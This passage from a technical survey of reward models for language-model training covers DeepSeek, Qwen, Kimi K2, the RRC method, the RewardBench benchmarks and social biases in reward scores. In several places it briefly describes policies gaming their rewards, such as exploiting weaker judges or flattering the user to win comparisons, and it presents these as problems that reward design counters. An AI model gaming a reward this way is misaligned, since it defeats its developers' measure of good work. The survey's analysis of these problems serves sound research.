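| Scalar, compares two answers | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model and DeepSeek-GRM have similar average scores but do well on different benchmarks. The Bradley-Terry model is almost 7 points better at identifying correct answers, which is surprising, since one would expect written reasoning to help most there. DeepSeek-GRM leads by more than that on RMB. It also leads on the fourth benchmark, RewardBench, which accounts for most of its lead in the overall average.

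### DeepSeek-V4 grades itself

DeepSeek then moved to written judgements for its flagship models. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used rules for reasoning and agent tasks and a generative reward model for general tasks, with a separate rubric (a written list of grading criteria) for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that its developers "dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models". DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

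For other tasks, the policy is also the judge and grades answers under a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer and judge well at the same time. DeepSeek says this makes the scores very robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

Using a shared model solves a problem NVIDIA ran into, where policies learned to exploit less capable judges as they improved. Here the judge improves whenever the policy does, but it also has the same blind spots. If the model wrongly dates a treaty to 1815, it may write that date and then mark it correct. A rubric helps only if it contains the right date or includes an instruction to look it up. DeepSeek's description of the judge gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with a separate reward model, so its claim of robustness rests on the quality of the finished models.

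DeepSeek now uses these rewards to train specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, rather than to train the final model directly. It then merges more than ten specialists into the final model by on-policy distillation, much as NVIDIA did with the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A judge's bias can still reach the final model, but only if a specialist learns it first.

DeepSeek has also partly reversed its position on learned scorers for reasoning. A program can check a final number but not a proof written in ordinary language, so for DeepSeekMath-V2, in late 2025, the company trained one language model to grade proofs under a rubric and another to check that the flaws the first reported were real. One of V4's test pipelines uses this kind of self-checking to select promising proofs, then has the model rewrite them in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Only the Lean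 checker decides whether a proof counts, so a mistake by the learned judge wastes time but can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

### Qwen's mathematics scorers

Qwen released the weights of its mathematics reward models, which combine rules with a learned score in another way. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, from September 2024, started from the supervised version of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its training data covered 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, with six sampled solutions to each. Qwen labelled the solutions by checking their final answers, without collecting preference judgements, and trained the model to score each correct solution above the incorrect ones.

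If a program can already check the answer, a learned score may seem unnecessary. Qwen used it to distinguish between solutions that the program treats alike. In reinforcement learning, the reward was

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution that the reward model dislikes, with $r_m = -2$, earns 0.27. A wrong solution that it likes, with $r_m = 4$, earns −0.12. Correct solutions always earn more than 0 and wrong ones always less, so the policy can't gain by fooling the reward model into accepting a wrong answer. It can still learn the reward model's tastes among correct solutions. This reward also varies when every answer in a group is right or wrong, whereas R1-Zero's rules would have taught the policy nothing in that case.

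In January 2025, Qwen added process reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which score every step of a solution. A common way to label steps for training is to have a language model continue from each step several times and accept the step if any continuation reaches the right answer. But the model may recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by luck, so this method can accept wrong steps. Qwen also had a large language model check each solution, and kept only the solutions for which both methods found the first error at the same step. This discarded more than half the data and gave better results.

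On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the 7-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 score of 73.5 and the larger one 78.3, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. Qwen also warned against judging step scorers only by best-of-$n$ sampling, because policies often reach correct answers through faulty steps, and a scorer that scores only the final answer will do well on such a test.

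### WorldPM and the limits of scale

For general preferences, Qwen went back to forum votes. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums, with Stack Exchange as the main source. Anthropic's preference model pretraining had used similar data, but with fewer pairs and smaller models. Qwen trained models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to see whether preference modelling improves predictably with scale, as language modelling does. The answer depended on the kind of test:

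- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains deliberate errors or is meant to mislead, models improved steadily with more data and more parameters.
- On questions with an objective answer, clear improvement appeared only in the larger models.
- On subjective preferences, collected from a limited number of people or from AI judges, there was no consistent improvement.

The third result is the most important for anyone planning a larger reward model. The researchers attribute it partly to style. Subjective tests often reward a particular style or length, while the larger models relied less on style, so the two effects may have cancelled out. If so, the flat curve reflects the tests as much as the models. The result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that votes from programmers and hobbyists contain little information about what a few hired annotators will like.

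Qwen fine-tuned WorldPM on three public preference datasets, including HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Starting from WorldPM improved many results by more than 5% over training without the forum stage. Qwen released the 72-billion-parameter model and the three fine-tuned versions.

Qwen3, released in 2025, combined three kinds of reward in its general reinforcement learning stage. Rules checked tasks such as following a required format. For questions with a reference answer, an earlier Qwen model scored the response against the reference. For the remaining tasks, which were the most subjective, Qwen used a conventional scalar reward model trained on human preferences. WorldPM had found no benefit from scale on such tasks.

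Several of the WorldPM researchers have since turned to generative judges. Their 2026 paper, *Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough*, argues that a judge can pick the right answer for the wrong reasons, so training should reward sound reasons too. DeepSeek-GRM's training rule scored only the verdict. Qwen's recent practice is harder to follow than its research. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers build rubric-like criteria into training, and notes that these developers often document this only in part.

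### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters released in July 2025, judged its own answers almost a year before DeepSeek-V4 did. As in other recipes, programs scored tasks with checkable results. For creative writing, open questions and other subjective tasks, K2 wrote several answers, and a second copy of the model, the critic, compared them in pairs under three kinds of rubric:

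- Core rubrics describe the behaviour that Moonshot wants everywhere, such as clarity, natural conversation and staying objective.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid tricks that might win comparisons unfairly. An answer may not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer.
- Human-written rubrics cover particular kinds of task.

Moonshot wrote its prescriptive rubrics to counter over-optimization. They explicitly ban flattery and self-praise, which are easy ways to please a judge. OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied the same principle to refusals. But such a list can only cover tricks that somebody has already noticed.

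Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from verifiable tasks. If K2 writes two programs and only one passes the tests, for example, training moves the critic's comparison of them towards the test result. Because these examples come from the current policy, the critic keeps learning from the kind of answers it will judge next.

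Moonshot hopes this also improves the critic's judgement on subjective tasks. Some of the improvement should carry over, since careful reading and attention to the instructions help in judging both essays and programs. But a critic can't learn from a test suite which of two correct explanations is kinder or funnier. The K2 report has no experiment that isolates the effect on subjective tasks. It does note that the rubrics tend to favour confident answers even where the question is ambiguous, because they discourage hedging. InstructGPT's labelling instructions had led to the opposite fault, too much hedging.

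Moonshot kept this division for Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Rules reward correct results on reasoning and agent tasks, and generative reward models judge more open-ended work. Moonshot now uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy can't adapt to the weaknesses of any one rubric.

### Do written judgements make better rewards?

The clearest case for written reasoning comes from checking mathematics. For Kimi k1.5, in January 2025, Moonshot trained two models to decide whether an answer matched the reference, each on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the model that gave only a score was right about 84.4% of the time, while the one that reasoned step by step first was right 98.5% of the time. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent takes several steps of algebra, which a score-only model has to do in a single pass. The benefit of reasoning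 is less obvious for choosing between two poems.

In *RRC* (August 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the two designs on general chat. They trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, then used each to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO, with eight answers per prompt. The generative models were clearly better at ranking pairs of answers. That advantage mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning with the usual method, where the reward is the probability the judge gives to "this answer is better" in a comparison with a reference answer.

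A judge that writes out its reasons first nearly always gives a probability close to 0 or 1. In a related test with a judge that rates one answer at a time, 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9. Two good answers may both get a reward near 1, so the policy can't learn which is better. Anthropic saw similarly extreme probabilities in 2022 when its feedback model reasoned before choosing.

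The proposed solution, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of the policy's eight answers, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. In the other, it compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers written in advance by a reference model, again with 0.1 per win. The table shows results for policies that reason before answering, with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

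| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model only) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Generative, wins against other answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
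| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

The generative model, used the usual way, beats the scalar model on AlpacaEval 2 but loses on the other two tests. With rankings, it wins on all three by a wide margin. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgements as the ranking method, using 3-billion-parameter judges, it scored at most 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for ranking answers by their wins against other answers. The pattern was the same with a Qwen policy.

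The study is weaker evidence that written judgements themselves help. The generative models trained on the annotators' written reasons as well as their choices, while the scalar models trained only on the choices. The researchers also changed the reward construction for the generative models alone. One could count wins just as easily with scalar scores, and without that test it's impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from the written judgements and how much from the counting.

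Win counts also don't show how much better one answer is than another. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, they earn 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and so on down to 0, whether the best answer is far better than the second or only slightly better. Anchors preserve more of the difference, because two similar answers will beat about the same number of anchors. This may partly explain why anchors usually did as well or better.

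The best method took 44% longer than the scalar reward and gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. These timings measure elapsed time, which understates the extra computation because eight copies of the judge ran on eight GPUs alongside the training. NVIDIA found that a single written judgement needs over 100 times the computation of a scalar score. The timings are also hard to reconcile with the number of comparisons, because the anchor method was faster even though pairing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons and pairing the eight answers with each other takes only 28. Wang and colleagues attribute its speed to preparing the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

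There is also a cheaper design between the two. The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the language model's usual output layer but writes no critique. It reads one answer and gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is then

$$P = \sum_{s} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

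and training raises it. On a three-point scale, suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected answer has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen answer wins with a 2 against a 1 (0.15) or with a 3 against a 1 or 2 (0.48), for a total of 0.63. A wide spread of probabilities shows that the model is unsure, or that annotators disagree about such answers, and a single score can't express either.

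The 7-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen2.5, averages 70.4 on the four benchmarks that DeepSeek used, slightly above DeepSeek-GRM-27B with one written judgement. The 32-billion-parameter version averages 74.2, which is more than DeepSeek-GRM reached with 32 judgements and a filter. The base models and training data differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the critique, but it does make generating 32 critiques per question harder to justify when the only goal is to rank answers.

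## How the released reward models fare in independent tests

Since 2024, researchers have been running common tests on released reward models, though outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's honesty checks on its unreleased preference models. The test results predict fairly well which reward model will pick the best of several answers, but they predict less well which will train the best policy. The tests also miss some of the social biases in the scores that reward models give.

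### RewardBench

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. On older test sets of human preferences, disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to 60–70%. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code.

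| Category | Items | What the pairs test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Telling good answers to open-ended requests from clearly weaker ones |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Spotting subtle flaws, such as a polished answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Preferring refusals of dangerous requests, but not of harmless ones that sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Telling correct code and mathematics from faulty versions |

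The category scores revealed weaknesses that an average would hide. UltraRM preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but it correctly preferred an answer for 94.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. This fits its training data, since UltraFeedback excluded safety conversations. On one set of trick questions in Chat Hard, Starling's 7B reward model chose correctly only 23.9% of the time, so it usually favoured the answer to the wrong question. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports that OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa model scored 38.5% on reasoning. That is below chance, possibly because the correct mathematics solutions are reference answers while the wrong ones come from language models, whose style the reward model may have learned to favour.

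Scores on *RewardBench* rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B led at launch, according to Ai2's announcement of the benchmark. In the *RewardBench* paper, it scores 81.4 and ArmoRM leads with 89.0. By December 2024, INF-ORM had reached 95.1, which left little room to tell good reward models apart. The overlap between *RewardBench* and Skywork's training data seems to have done little harm.

A more serious doubt was whether a high RewardBench score meant a useful reward model. Lambert and colleagues had left that question for later work, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after training. In the experiment, described in LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had each reward model choose among them, and trained a separate copy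 of Llama on each set of choices with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The vote counts imply only about a dozen policies, so the exact correlation is not reliable.

The problem seems to have been RewardBench's pairs rather than accuracy as a measure. When the same team tested reward models on human preferences, accuracy predicted the policies' results better than the other measures the team tried, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

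### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench in two ways. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users, whereas the first benchmark mostly reused prompts from existing tests. Each ordinary item has one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score for guessing to 25%.

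Three of the six domains (mathematics, safety and staying on topic, called "focus") rework older categories. The other three are new:

- Factuality items contain small errors, often deep inside a long answer.
- Precise instruction following adds a condition to the prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks which answer meets it.
- Ties items have many right answers. Asked for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

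The second condition for ties matters in training. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. The order is right, but a policy trained on these scores gains more by changing "green" to "red" than by changing "brown" to "green", so it would learn to answer "red" every time.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on the newer benchmark than on the first. INF-ORM, for instance, fell from 95.1 to 76.5. The format accounts for some of the drop. A model that prefers any given wrong answer to the right one 5% of the time can fail on up to 15% of items when each item has three wrong answers. This would explain at most about half of INF-ORM's drop, so the new questions must be harder too.

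These are results for some of the best-placed models:

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| PGRM, from Databricks | 80.0 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 50.6 |
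| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

If Skywork's experimental version is excluded, the company's 8-billion-parameter model ranks first, ahead of much larger ones. Every model in the table scores lowest on precise instructions. Gemini and Claude are general-purpose language models that acted as judges, and both date from 2025, so these results don't show how well current models judge. The RewardBench 2 entry in a Stanford database of benchmarks covers 188 tested models and does not list the benchmark as saturated.

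Results on the new benchmark also hint that developers had tuned their models to the old one. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, but matched less closely among other groups' models.

### Picking answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. Average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for its own scores on coding and mathematics. The correlation may be weaker when the answers come from a stronger model.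 Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, and the table shows five of these runs. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within each column. Before PPO, the Tülu model scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

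| Reward model's starting weights | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

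The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but almost useless for PPO training. Another reward model, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, raised the policy's score by 6.1 points in PPO training.

Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to PPO results partly because PPO stopped benefiting from higher reward model accuracy at a fairly low level. Nine reward models with Tülu starting weights and suitable training prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the nine resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Ai2's earlier experiments with UltraFeedback had also produced similar policies from very different reward models. Skywork, however, got much better chat results from its more accurate second series, so the level at which the benefit ends may depend on the policy and the tests.

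The match between reward model and policy also mattered. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Even the different lineages were closely related, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in the training Ai2 and Meta did afterwards. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with a different tokenizer from Tülu's because combining them is complicated, so they did not test, for example, a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

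It is not clear why lineage matters so much. The Llama and Tülu reward models in the table were trained on the same preference pairs, so a lack of suitable data cannot be the reason. PPO's value function may be part of the answer. Developers often initialize it from the reward model's weights, as OpenAI did, and a mismatch between the value function and the policy could make training less effective. The finding rests on one policy and three reward models built on Llama Instruct, although it held when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. The rule is not universal, because NVIDIA successfully trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a judge built from Qwen3, although that judge was much larger and generated written reasoning.

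RewardBench, RM-Bench and LMArena's benchmark all gave the Llama-based reward models high scores as well, so switching accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, says companies that want to filter data or choose among answers can use the highest-scoring reward model for their domain. He says those doing RLHF should use the leading model's data and methods to train their own reward model to match their policy model.

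### Values that come with the base model

A reward model also gets some of its abilities from its base model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6% on mathematics, slightly more than one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama (69.9%). Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a closely related model, higher than other reward models did.

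*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether values also carry over from the base model, using ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2: both versions of Skywork's 27B model, the 27B version of QRM, and a 2B model from the GRM series. The other six are built on Llama 3: Skywork's 8B model, the 8B version of QRM, URM, ArmoRM, and two more GRMs.

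The researchers had each reward model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family"). For each model and question, they compared the median ranks of the two groups of words.

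The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would outrank one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

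Among their ten top-scoring words, the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, so saying that Llama prefers agency would overstate the result. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary covers five moral themes. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. These results are harder to interpret because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks a word highly as both best and worst is not clearly expressing a value.

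The ten leaderboard models are also a flawed sample because several share Skywork's data or weights, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, before and after instruction tuning.

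They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, much as DPO does. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the word's score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to write. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.4 for a word, the logarithms differ by 1.39 and the score is 0.35. If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in ten million, the logarithms differ by 4.6, but the score is practically zero. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

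### Whether more preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They trained one pair on Skywork's corrected dataset of 77,000 preference pairs, saving both models every 1,000 steps and repeating the word test. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

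Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. With about 100,000 pairs or more, which many developers have, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models largely disappeared.

The result did not extend to a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B. A reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount of data. The GRM reward models were trained on more than 630,000 pairs and still showed a marked gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. However, GRM training deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. In their own runs, the researchers froze the original weights and trained small additions to them. Training all the weights might remove more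 of the difference, or remove it with less data.

### Stereotypes and gender

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for more familiar social biases. They ran 27 models on existing datasets, turning each dataset into pairs of answers for the models to score, as in RewardBench. They studied five reward models closely: Skywork's corrected 8B model, ArmoRM, INF-ORM, InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B.

Some of the datasets have right answers, and on these the five models preferred the safe response in 84–92% of safety pairs and the action that follows a social norm in 88–95% of short moral stories. INF-ORM had the best RewardBench score of the five but did not come first in any of these domains.

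StereoSet measures bias rather than correctness. It gives a short context and three continuations, of which one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. Skywork's model chose the anti-stereotypical continuation over the stereotypical one 49% of the time, which looks neutral. But the overall figure combined a preference for stereotypes about gender (36%) and professions (42%) with a preference against those about race (57%) and religion (60%). Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 clearly preferred stereotypes about professions, and none clearly preferred the reverse of either.

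The second bias test, WinoGender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun or other gendered expression. Skywork's model preferred the female version 27% of the time and Eurus 65%. ArmoRM was almost even, at 51%. Yet ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed this bias.

Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to favor irrelevant text. Given a relevant but stereotypical continuation and an irrelevant one, four of the five models chose the relevant one in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2, which avoided stereotypes best, chose the irrelevant one in 56% of pairs. In best-of-$n$ sampling, such a model might pass over relevant answers.

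Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared these results with RewardBench scores for the 24 models that had them. The second column leaves out policies trained with DPO, whose probabilities can also be used as scores.

| Measure | Correlation, all 24 models | Correlation, 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
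| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 | – |

Reward models with better RewardBench scores therefore tend to show less racial and religious stereotyping. For gender, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The racial and religious correlations may reflect the base model more than the quality of the reward model, because they disappear when reward models are compared only with others from the same base-model family. This fits what Christian and colleagues found for agency and communion.

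### How large the biases are, and whether policies learn them

The measured biases depend heavily on the wording of the test. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, the share of female versions that Skywork's model preferred rose from 27% to 39%. InternLM2 went from favouring irrelevant text to choosing the relevant continuation about 87% of the time, so its apparent trade-off may mostly reflect an unclear prompt. On properly matched pairs from a test of everyday ethics, INF-ORM's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 99.6% when the question was clearer. The preference for gender stereotypes was more robust and kept its direction under the new wording.

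One-word answers and sentence completions are also very different from what a policy normally generates. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which high-scoring answers of several words showed similar patterns, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Neither team trained a policy, so neither has shown that these biases carry over to one. Christian and colleagues go too far when they describe the differences in top-scoring words as differences in the behaviour of trained language models. There are still good reasons to expect some effect. The formula behind DPO implies that the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. With $\beta = 0.05$, a bias of 0.1 points between two otherwise equal answers multiplies the odds of the favoured one over the other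 by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Training rarely reaches that optimum, but OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows that a small, consistent preference in a reward can spread through a policy's writing.

The usual choice of reward model could make inherited leanings hard to notice. Malik and colleagues' results support choosing a reward model from the same lineage as the policy, but such a model probably shares the policy's leanings. It would do little to correct them, so comparing the policy before and after RLHF might show hardly any change. A more direct test would be to train copies of one policy against reward models that differ only in their base model, then compare what the copies write.
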